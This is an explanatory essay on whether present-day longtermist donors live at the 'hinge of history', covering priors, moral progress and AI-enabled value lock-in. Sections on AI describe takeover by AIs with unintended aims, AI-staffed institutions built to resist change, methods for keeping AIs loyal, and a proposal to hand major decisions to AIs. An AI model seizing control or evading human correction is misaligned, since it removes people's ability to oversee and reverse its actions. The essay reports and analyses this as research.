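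The same goes for extinction risk. Shlegeris suggests that nuclear weapons alone might carry a risk of 0.1 per cent per century. If every century were equally dangerous, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 centuries and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Anyone who thinks our time is typical should therefore expect a fairly short future. A very long future is likely only if the risk falls, in which case the dangerous period would be unusual.

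He also points out that the argument would count against saving. If money can grow for centuries, people who live early can do far more good by investing than people who live late, which makes them just as exceptional as people at a hinge would be. MacAskill doesn't contradict himself, because his definition of influence leaves out investment. But if it is suspicious that we have an extraordinary chance to do good by spending, it should also be suspicious that we have one by saving.

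Some people take this coincidence as evidence that we live in a simulation, since later civilisations would probably simulate a decisive period more often than a dull one. MacAskill raised this possibility in his 2019 essay but was reluctant to put much weight on it. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that simulated people and the real people they copy would reason in the same way, and so would choose the same policy. The real people's effect on a vast future, he argued, could outweigh anything that happened in the simulations.

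Shulman also gave two reasons to expect early people to have more influence. As the population grows, each person controls a smaller share of what happens. Also, if there were a one in 1,000 chance each year that civilisation settled into a permanent state, it would almost certainly do so within a million years, leaving later people little to decide. MacAskill found these arguments powerful but described a case in which they fail. If people needed computers the size of solar systems to predict the effects of their actions, the most influential people would live late, however many others were alive.

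He gives little weight to a simpler argument, that early people matter more because more people come after them. The first person who ever lives has only twice as many people after them as the person in the middle of history, and a factor of two makes little difference when the prior is one in a hundred million.

### One planet and a burst of growth

If civilisation has a long future, our time is unusual because everybody lives on one planet and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. MacAskill thinks both of these observable facts should considerably raise our estimate of our own influence.

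While humanity lives on one planet, a single disaster could kill everyone. Civilisation is also tiny compared with what it would become if it spread to other stars, so a donor's money is a much larger share of all resources now than it would be then. Ideas also spread more easily now, because people can speak to almost anyone on Earth immediately, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

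Living on only one planet may add less danger than it seems to. MacAskill puts the risk of a large asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million per year. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at about one in six and attributes nearly two-thirds of that to AI that doesn't share human aims. A second planet would give little protection against an AI able to take over the first.

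The small size of civilisation is a better argument, but it applies to a long period. MacAskill thinks humanity could stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. It might then spend much longer within the solar system, where messages between the main settlements would take hours at most. So people in 2500 might have the same advantages that we do.

He considers economic growth the strongest reason to think our time is unusually influential. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. If it grew by only 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10^86 times as large, which is 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow long before then. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky compares our situation to living on a "rocket ship that took off five seconds ago".

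Fast growth matters because it usually comes with fast technological change. If a few inventions will decide the future, people are more likely to make one of them when technology is changing quickly. MacAskill reasons that anyone who sees even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around the present.

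But if we spread the 10 per cent evenly over 10,000 years, each century gets 0.1 per cent and each twenty-year period gets 0.02 per cent. To favour the present decades, we would need a reason to think the decisive inventions will come at the start of the 10,000 years.

One commenter on the 2019 essay gave a reason to favour this century as the most influential time. Economic growth has sped up several times in human history, most recently with the industrial revolution. If it became ten times faster again, output could grow more in one century than in all of history so far. The commenter put the chance of another such revolution within a century at well over 10 per cent. It would bring many more inventions in the next hundred years, but knowing this wouldn't help a donor decide whether to spend in the first decade or the sixth.

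Fast change can also reduce what a longtermist can do. In a stable world, few people pay for projects that take centuries to succeed, so a patient person can find good ones cheaply. MacAskill notes that this advantage disappears if new technology keeps upsetting long-term plans.

He still gives these facts a lot of weight. In 2019 he started from a prior of one in 100,000 that this was the most influential century. He raised it to between 0.1 and 1 per cent after considering that we live early in history, on a single planet and in a period of fast growth, though he called these figures "very made-up and very unstable". The increase implies a Bayes factor of between about 100 and 1,000. So by his own estimates, informal evidence about our place in history can be much stronger than a trial with a Bayes factor of 3.

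### The next thousand years

The prior is much higher for the restricted hinge claim, which covers only times that a donor's money could reach. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* supposes that there will be one twenty-year period in the next thousand years when longtermists should spend their savings. The prior chance that we are living in it would then be one in 50. That is low enough to make us sceptical, but ordinary evidence could overcome that scepticism.

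The strength of the evidence we need depends heavily on which claim we are trying to establish:

| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| You are among the million most influential of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| You are among the million most influential people alive now or still to come, with a 10 per cent chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 |
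| A decisive event happens in the next century, measuring history in centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 220 |
| A decisive event happens in the next century, measuring history in lives | 1 in 20 | 2 |
| The best twenty years for spending in the next thousand are happening now | 1 in 50 | 5 |

The last row comes closest to the donor's choice, and a Bayes factor of 5 is a low requirement. But the arguments from a single planet and from fast growth may not meet it. People in 2200 or 2400 may also live on one planet and have an economy growing at a rate that can't last. They would then have nearly the same evidence as we do, so the Bayes factor in favour of our own decades would be close to 1. MacAskill therefore thinks these arguments support the next few centuries, or even the next few thousand years, about as well as they support the present. To favour the present decades, a donor needs evidence that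 people in 2200 would not share, such as signs that a decisive technology will arrive within twenty years and that money spent before then could change the outcome.

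## Would later people make better decisions?

MacAskill's other argument against the hinge claim is that people's influence has historically grown as they have gained knowledge and opportunities. Both should go on growing, so the people we could pass our money to would probably do more good with it than we can. This argument doesn't depend on a prior, so even someone who started out thinking we quite likely live at the hinge would have to count it as evidence against the idea.

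### From 1600 to the present

MacAskill asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have spent money on doing good directly or passed it on to us. He thinks they should have passed it on. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could have killed everyone in 1600, but hardly anyone knew of these dangers and nobody could have prevented them. The only good opportunity he grants is changing the values of the time, which may not count as direct spending.

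The same European believed that witches could summon storms, that mice grew out of straw, and that a murdered body would bleed if the murderer came near. Someone with these beliefs had no idea how long the future might be and could not have made a sensible guess about how to improve it.

MacAskill gives most weight to moral progress. People in 1600 thought slavery was natural and just, gave lower moral standing to women and people of other races and religions, and celebrated torture. A generous person with those beliefs might well have left a fortune to the fight against heresy, which would have been worse than wasting the money.

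The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer. Computing pioneers such as Alan Turing had already seen that AI might be dangerous, but there was little anyone could do about it. Scientists didn't develop the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and they came to agree that people were changing the climate only between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, which asks how to compare futures containing different numbers of people, became a serious field after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that, without that work, anyone would reliably have put existential risk ahead of other causes.

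MacAskill also checks whether the trend holds for helping people alive at the time. It seems to, though we might expect the reverse because the world has grown richer and solved many of its easier problems. In the 1920s nobody had cheap lifesaving medicines to give to the poorest people. By the 1970s such medicines existed, and eradicating smallpox turned out to be an enormous bargain. MacAskill thinks a donor could not have picked it out beforehand, because so many aid projects had failed. The example also shows that opportunities can close, since smallpox has already been eradicated.

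### What we still don't know

If careful people in 1970 lacked ideas that now seem essential, we probably lack some too. MacAskill lists several gaps. We don't know how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or whether civilisation would recover from a smaller one. We know little about how to forecast more than a few years ahead.

Any of these could change what a donor should pay for. For example, if civilisation would almost certainly recover from a war that killed most people, a longtermist should concentrate on the few dangers that could kill everybody. If it probably wouldn't recover, preventing the war could be nearly as important as preventing extinction.

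The gaps in moral knowledge are just as large. Philosophers have no good theory of how to value a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, or of what to do if an action might create infinite value. They have done little work on whether it would be good on balance for civilisation to continue, and they don't know how to act when they are unsure which moral theory is right. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill asked how people should live alongside trillions of AI beings and said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

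Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was the least advanced of the arts and sciences, and so might have the furthest to go. MacAskill agrees, but points out that this is hard to reconcile with Parfit's belief that we live at the hinge of history. If ethics has barely begun, the people who will know best how to use a great opportunity have yet to be born. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, a 2026 post on the blog Philosophical Multicore, gives a rough sign of how young the field is. Of the notable philosophical thought experiments listed on Wikipedia, two thirds date from after 1900 and more than half from 1960 or later. Such a list probably favours recent work, but many of the field's tools do seem to be new.

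### How far the trend goes

Mogensen objects that MacAskill compares every past date with the present and says little about whether people's influence grew between past dates, such as from 800 to 1200 or from 1200 to 1600. MacAskill's examples mainly show that we have unusual influence compared with everyone before us. That pattern fits a steady rise in influence and a single peak in our own time equally well. By his own sampling rule, we should also start out doubting that we are so unusual.

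Medicine is one case in which later people could do more good, since donors could save lives more cheaply in 1970 than in 1920. But fifty years of improvement in one field is a short trend from which to predict the next few centuries.

We can also extrapolate trends in knowledge more safely than trends in opportunity. People seldom lose a major scientific discovery once it is in wide use, and MacAskill expects later generations to have better education, better computers and perhaps enhanced brains. But opportunities come and go. For example, if some group used AI to fix its own values in place, people a century later might understand far more than we do and still be unable to change anything.

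Learning will eventually slow, and MacAskill thinks it may have been slowing for fifty years. He uses this to answer the objection that his argument implies every generation should wait for the next. Once understanding levels off, people who wait longer learn little more and have less of the future left to improve.

As an invented example, suppose again that a donor has a 60 per cent chance of choosing well and so doing 1 unit of good. Waiting one generation adds ten percentage points to that chance, and each further generation adds half as much as the one before. Each handover carries a 5 per cent risk of losing the money.

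| Generations of waiting | Chance of choosing well | Chance that the money survives | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | 0.600 |
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 0.665 |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 0.677 |
| 3 | 77.5% | 86% | 0.664 |

The donor's money does most good if the grandchildren's generation spends it. But if the risk at each handover were 20 per cent, the expected good after one generation would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the donor should spend the money now.

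### Moral progress, or movement towards us

We judge the people of 1600 by our own values, so it's no surprise that they do worse than we do, and history was bound to look to us like a movement towards those values. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this problem in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from their research group, Forethought. They quote Douglas Hofstadter's description of friends standing along a beach at sunset, where the line of light on the water seems to each friend to point straight at their own feet.

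In his earlier paper, MacAskill treated moral progress as the most important reason to think we have more influence than people in 1600. The later essay expresses much more doubt about whether such progress will continue. Liberal values may have spread by luck, and might not have spread if Germany had won the Second World War. They may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have come to agree because disagreement was bad for trade and risked war. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it, though a better argument was not what changed their beliefs.

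The world's values may not be becoming more alike. The Forethought essay mentions a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev of attitudes to matters such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia over forty years. Western countries became more accepting, while attitudes in Africa and Asia stayed the same or moved the other way. Moorhouse and MacAskill had not checked the study, and the result depends on which values researchers choose to measure.

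Some things have also got worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Enslaved people, women and colonised nations won better treatment partly by organising and protesting. Farmed animals and people who might never exist can't do this, and companies could design digital minds that never complain. The process that corrected many past wrongs may therefore fail to correct those that remain.

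These points weaken the argument for deferring to later people, but they don't refute all of it. Some of the cruelty of 1600 rested on factual mistakes. Courts executed people for witchcraft because they believed witches had real powers, and a society that learns otherwise has improved by almost anyone's standards. Where a moral view doesn't depend on facts, a donor has less reason to expect later opinions to be better rather than just different.

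### Belief, motivation and power

Later people who know more than we do will do more good only if they also care enough to act on what they know and have the power to make a difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power, even given time to reflect and no disaster in the meantime, would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to bring it about.

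The motivation they mean is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone may care deeply about fighting poverty and still have no interest in hearing that another cause matters more. New evidence about what is best won't change what that person does.

People agree on a good deal today, but the Forethought essay argues that this may not last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support a cure for malaria. With far better technology, the first might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might think those minds almost worthless.

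A simple model shows how agreement could break down. Imagine moral views as points on a map, with everyone starting in the same place and taking random steps as they reflect. The average distance between two people then grows with the square root of the time they spend reflecting:

average distance between two views ∝ √(time spent reflecting)

In this model, a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart. But the steps are random only if nothing pulls people in the same direction, and good arguments might. The model gives a reason not to rely on present agreement, but it doesn't show whether reflection would really drive people apart.

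Whether people's moral views would converge depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, careful people might all discover the same facts, but those facts could be strange and demanding. Many of us already accept that we ought to give more to charity but don't. And if believing a moral truth always made people want to act on it, some would avoid learning it.

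If there are no such facts, the right values for each person may be the ones they would hold after ideal reflection. Those values would be easier to act on, but different people could end up with different ones. Even two people who both came to believe in maximising pleasure could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them with the fewest resources.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, because each extra purchase adds less to their lives, but the evidence from today's rich is discouraging. Forethought puts the wealth of the world's billionaires at about 16 trillion dollars, which would earn 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about 50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

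All this matters less to a donor. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the world will achieve most of the good it could, which is a very high standard. A donor only needs successors who would make better decisions than the donor would, and can try to choose people who share the wish to do what is best. That wish might not survive several handovers, though, and even a few wise successors could achieve little if everyone else with power ignored them.

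### Bargaining between different views

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining. They think that if only a minority came to hold the right moral view and cared about acting on it, its members might still get much of what they wanted by trading with everyone else. This minority could be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

In one of their examples, most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar society, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get nearly everything it cared about, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies.

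Trade helps much less when both sides want as much as they can get of the same thing. Two groups that each wanted to fill the universe with worship of their own god could do no better than divide it. If, on the right moral view, more resources are always better, its supporters may face rivals who also always want more.

The Forethought essay also warns about threats. Someone who knows you care about animals could threaten to torture them unless you hand over your resources. Suppose people used 99 per cent of all resources for good ends and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If good and bad counted equally, the future's value would be 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, close to the best possible value of 1. If each unit of bad counted a hundred times as much as each unit of good, the value would be 0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, which is worse than nothing.

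A bargain also has to include the right people. If a handful of people held all the power, probably none of them would belong to the one in a million. Majority voting could also shut out minorities, by banning things that most people hardly care about but a few value greatly.

MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. The arguments in the essay raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. These are personal guesses, and they don't compare later people with us. But they suggest that a donor shouldn't expect later people to put most things right just because they have had longer to think.

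### A century of inquiry in a few years

So far the better-informed successors have been people born long after the donor, but AI could change that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields that need few slow experiments, such as mathematics and computer science. Much of moral philosophy needs no experiments. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, argue that AI tools could change philosophy as much as writing did.

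If AI did a century's worth of inquiry in ten years, today's donors could use the results themselves. Suppose that waiting for the results would raise the chance of choosing well from 60 to 80 per cent, that choosing well does one unit of good, and that each year brings a 1 per cent chance of losing the money or the opportunity. Acting now would yield 0.6 units on average. If the inquiry took a hundred years, the chance of keeping both the money and the opportunity would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so waiting would yield 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29 units. If it took ten years, the chance would be about 90 per cent and waiting would yield 0.72 units.

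But AI might also bring a century's worth of danger in the same ten years. The chance of keeping the money and the opportunity would then be 37 per cent again, and the donor should act now. A short wait is attractive only if AI speeds up the growth of understanding more than it speeds up the arrival of dangers.

People themselves won't think ten times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In an afternoon, an AI might produce a sound moral argument that its readers would need years to absorb. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, said that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming."

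How well AI can do moral philosophy is also uncertain. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives roughly 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AIs able to find the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. One reason for his optimism is that people can do philosophy even though evolution selected our ancestors for having children, not for philosophy.

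The main difficulty is that nobody can check the answers to moral questions. Adelstein describes a plan in which philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever they conclude, and the best of those AIs then grade the next generation. This relies on people and AIs being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Carl Shulman proposes training several AIs to weigh evidence and intuitions in different ways. Researchers would see which did best on forecasts and other questions with checkable answers, then ask that one the moral questions.

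Either plan could fail if an AI starts from mistaken moral intuitions. It might reason from them to a consistent set of mistaken views, and its success at forecasting would not reveal the mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this but still expects AIs to get closer to the truth than people do.

The AI researcher known as davidad is more confident, suggesting in *Dialogue* that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from merely copying human values to understanding what it means to be good. The models' sensible answers to familiar moral questions are some evidence for this. But they are weaker evidence of how well models would handle questions about infinite value or digital minds, where there is no agreed human answer to check theirs against.

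Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes eventually letting AIs make most major decisions. He thinks people would usually ignore correct but unwelcome moral advice, whereas developers could build AIs that act on it. Before any handoff, he would want strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, reason well about philosophy and will keep revising their values. The handoff would solve the problem of motivation by giving power to whoever has the best beliefs, but it would leave people with little ability to step in if those beliefs were wrong.

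### How AI could make judgement worse

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve human reasoning on the whole, but they describe ways it could do damage. Governments and other groups already spend perhaps 10 billion dollars a year on propaganda. With AI, anyone could have the equivalent of a large team of skilled lawyers and marketers arguing for a falsehood. People might respond by distrusting every argument they can't answer, including the good ones. A donor who had waited ten years for better advice might then be unable, or unwilling, to recognise it.

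People may also choose AI advisers that agree with them. The Forethought essay points out that politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put that outlook into practice, not whether it is wrong. An environmentalist or a religious believer could set an AI to reflect for the equivalent of a million years without letting it question the beliefs they started with.

Hundreds of millions of people already consult AI about their political opinions and how to treat others, according to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. If most of them use a few similar models, a flaw in those models could spread the same moral mistake across much of the world. Human advisers also make mistakes, but their mistakes differ from one adviser to another, and people can notice when advisers disagree.

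*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that AI could help people design ideas that spread easily whether or not they are true. Harmful ideas have spread widely without AI. Belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe, even though Europeans had been printing books for about 150 years by 1600.

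## Could AI fix values in place before later people can act?

Europeans eventually stopped executing people for witchcraft. The judges who believed in it died, younger ones replaced them, and nobody had the power to keep the old laws in force for ever. Anyone who leaves money to later people is counting on them to correct our mistakes in the same way, which they couldn't do if values were already locked in.

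*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes in detail how AI could fix values in place. They focus on what would be feasible and say little about whether anyone would want to do it. They define lock-in as an event that leaves only a few long-run outcomes with any real probability, where many were possible before. Society could still change after a lock-in, for example through an endless cycle of booms and slumps. The people in charge might even be free to change course but never choose to, which MacAskill regards as one of the central cases.

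### An institution that keeps its aims

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that people could fix values in place by storing them without loss, staffing an institution with AI that stays loyal to them, and giving that institution enough power to stop anyone from disrupting it.

Constitutions and scriptures already preserve values to some extent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that they have helped institutions survive for centuries, because people can copy them unchanged. But people still have to interpret these texts in cases the writers never imagined. An AGI trained to understand a text could explain how it applies to such cases. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US constitution requires, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

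Because the AGI would be a computer file, its keepers could use error correction. Suppose they hold several copies, compare them every year, and repair any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of suffering damage in a year, the chance that damage hits most of them in the same year is:

With three copies: (3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With eleven copies: about 0.0000000004

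With eleven copies, the chance of such a failure in a million years would be less than one in 2,000. Keeping the copies far apart would protect them from fires and local wars.

Keeping the AIs loyal is harder, because their goals may change as they learn about the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest putting any important or unfamiliar decision to a fresh copy of the original AI, whose goals have had no chance to drift. This copy would need a briefing, which could be slanted and mislead it, so the institution could brief several copies differently and have them debate the decision. It could also keep resetting the AIs in routine jobs to an earlier, well-tested state. A majority vote among the AIs would remove random changes, but not a mistake they all share, such as one that comes from training them on a slightly wrong version of the constitution.

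The last step assumes a "dominant institution", one whose military and economic power is uncontested. It could keep everything it needs in each of many places, so only a worldwide disaster could destroy it. The worst natural disasters threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and an AI civilisation with other energy sources could survive that. Loyal AIs would far outnumber everyone else and would watch for people building rival armies or trying to settle space beyond the institution's reach. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

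Several things could still defeat such an institution. Nobody yet knows how to give an AGI exactly the aims its makers intend. If developers never learn, they can't build this kind of institution, but AIs with unintended aims might then take control, which would be no better for later people. If developers do learn, the same knowledge will make AI safer and lock-in easier. AIs that think freely about ethics might also reject the institution's founding principles. The institution could forbid such thinking, or even halt all new technology, but then it might not leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. A stronger alien civilisation could overpower it, and in the very distant future it would run out of usable energy.

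### Other routes to a fixed future

MacAskill describes more routes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He assumes that AGI will arrive within our lifetimes and speed up technological change so much that many of these routes open within years or decades. Civilisation has kept changing so far, but he suggests it could still settle into one state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before landing in a single slot.

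AI-enforced institutions wouldn't need a world government. A single country could use AI to enforce a permanent constitution. Two countries could sign a permanent treaty if each could check that the other's military and police AIs would obey it, and both might want one to avoid war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such agreements could last even if both sides came to regret them. A country might also bind itself to retaliate against a nuclear attack, even if retaliating would hurt its own people.

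Concentrating power would remove the competition that has forced many states to change. MacAskill thinks a dictator is unlikely to reflect at length and then give power away, although this is possible in principle. His reasons are that dictators don't have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them, and that people who win power struggles are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths.

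So far, death has limited how long any dictator could rule. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would also let today's rulers keep power, without needing copies.

Even if people go on dying, they may be able to design their successors. Most new beings will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what the AIs want. A dictator wouldn't have to spy on a population designed to be loyal, but designing successors could lock in values without a dictator too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, moral progress could stop once each generation can design the next to share its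 opinions.

People may also learn to modify themselves. A religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt, and others might face strong social pressure to make themselves incapable of holding views their community finds abhorrent. Some changes would remove any reason to reverse them, such as choosing to want to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to.

Settling space could fix the distribution of power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen soon after an intelligence explosion, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at that moment, and auctioning them would favour whoever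 was richest.

A group could eventually gain permanent control even if it could secure its power for only a short time at first. It might be secure for ten years, use those years to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and carries a 10 per cent chance that the group loses power. Twenty stages would take more than ten million years, and the group's chance of surviving them all would be 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. If it also halved the risk from each stage to the next, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, its chance of keeping power for ever would be about 81 per cent.

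People have often tried to end disagreement by force. Pope Innocent III began a crusade in 1209 that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. People with better motives may be tempted too. MacAskill observes that a democrat who could rule out any future fascist government might think it reckless not to.

### How much this century might settle

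MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose that the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with equal chances:

variance now = 0.5 × (0 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

A fall of a third would leave about 0.167. One way to get there is a one in three chance that some event settles the matter completely, with no change otherwise:

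expected variance later = (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.167

But the variance would fall by about as much if this century's events were certain to move the chance of a good future from 50 per cent to either 79 or 21 per cent. In that case, nothing would be locked in. MacAskill's estimate is therefore compatible with a one in three chance of lock-in but doesn't require it. The estimate is also a personal judgement, not derived from a model.

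MacAskill attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Human extinction might not settle the long-term future, because others might take our place. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also gives aliens about an even chance of settling our part of the universe if nobody from Earth does. If both chances were even, the region would stay empty in one case in four. An AI takeover would probably also leave a civilisation, run by AIs. MacAskill argues that anyone who can predict that an AI civilisation would be worse than ours should also be able to compare different human futures, such as one dominated by the United States and one dominated by China.

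In 2020, MacAskill thought that the most influential people might well live within the next few thousand years, but saw no strong reason to think this century more likely than others. If events settled the future at an even rate over 3,000 years, they would settle about 3 per cent of it each century. His new estimate for this century is ten times as high.

The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. His 2020 paper counted the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in in the discount rate, separately from influentialness. A great deal could be settled this century even if a donor has little chance to affect the result. But a high risk of lock-in weakens the paper's practical advice, since money saved for later people is worth less if they may have no choice left.

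He explained his change of mind to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He had relied on the "outside view", which starts from base rates and long-run trends. He then informally tracked people who reasoned from the details of how things work, and found that they had made better predictions about the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and the growth of AI. He wished he had tested this more formally, and said that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, didn't share many of his current views. The successful predictions also looked only a few years ahead. They are some reason to trust his expectations about AI in the 2030s, but little reason to trust anyone's view of whether an institution could last a million years.

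### What the critics deny

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson responds to the case for lock-in that MacAskill makes in *What We Owe the Future*. He denies that AI would keep an institution loyal to its original values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, he argues, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age, but its values change too, and it "consistently rots". A reader of the post added that firms decay as founders leave and staff become arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent.

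None of these examples has the safeguards that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. No nation can bring back its founders from a saved copy and let them overrule the current government. But the safeguards protect an institution's aims better than its competence. After a thousand years, a fresh copy of the original AI would depend on the AIs it was checking for almost everything it knew about the current world. The institution could therefore become less competent even if every file remained intact.

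Hanson also denies that one power is likely to dominate. Many immortal beings could go on competing, and he thinks a single power could take over only if one AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which he doubts will happen. Even a power that ruled Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. This last point matters little to a donor, who couldn't keep a fund going that long.

Competition may also leave later people little choice. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), argues that technology could remove most causes of change, including ageing, disorder and natural disasters, but that military competition might continue. In that case, the most aggressive and hard-working beings might fill the galaxy whether or not anyone wanted them to. Hanson also thinks competition may eventually lead to similar values everywhere, though more slowly than a central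 power would. If so, later people would have longer to act, but competition might still determine which values could survive.

Karnofsky also gives reasons why competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, or the great powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty. He adds that a society that avoids lock-in can still choose it in any later year, but may then never be able to reverse it. Still, he calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century, and thinks most of that case would hold without it.

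Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, accept that AI might preserve values but question how a dominant institution would arise. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are all ways of preventing one. Goldstein and Salib therefore see no obvious path from AGI to dominance if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. They also doubt that groups with different values would agree to a permanent bargain enforced by AI when they could instead make contracts and laws and revise them later.

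They also question whether AI agents would be loyal, since the agents may have goals of their own that conflict with those of the leaders they serve. People who avoid moral arguments to protect their values would have to cut themselves off from everyone who might persuade them. First ownership of space needn't decide who benefits in the end. Standard Oil and US Steel once had enormous advantages, but neither dominates world markets today.

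Goldstein and Salib also question how bad lock-in would be. They argue that markets can give people much of what they want even if everyone is selfish and nobody's values ever improve. They admit that this is less reassuring if welfare consists of something other than getting what you want. It also offers no reassurance about farmed animals, which can neither buy nor vote.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about institutions is weaker where AI lets rulers rule without human help. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, they discussed how loyal AI armies and bureaucracies could remove that need and make autocracies more competitive. Even if most countries remained liberal, an autocracy that overtook them could become the dominant institution.

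### How long the choice stays open

Suppose lock-in has the same chance, h, of happening in every year. The chance that later people still have a choice after t years is

chance still open = (1 − h)^t

If money spent now would have its full effect even after a lock-in, and money held back would then be useless, waiting is better only if

good done by successors ÷ good done by acting now > 1 ÷ (1 − h)^t

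The good done by successors here means what they would achieve if the choice stayed open, including any benefit from having more money.

| Yearly chance of lock-in | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% open; successors must do 1.01 times as much good | 97% open; 1.03 times | 90% open; 1.11 times |
| 0.4% | 96% open; 1.04 times | 89% open; 1.13 times | 67% open; 1.49 times |
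| 1% | 90% open; 1.11 times | 74% open; 1.35 times | 37% open; 2.73 times |
| 5% | 60% open; 1.67 times | 21% open; 4.66 times | 0.6% open; 169 times |

A 0.4 per cent yearly chance of lock-in adds up to roughly a one in three chance within a century. In MacAskill's example, the successor chooses rightly 80 per cent of the time and the donor 60 per cent, so the successor does 1.33 times as much good. That advantage would justify waiting about 72 years if the yearly chance of lock-in were 0.4 per cent, 29 years if it were 1 per cent, and less than six years if it were 5 per cent.

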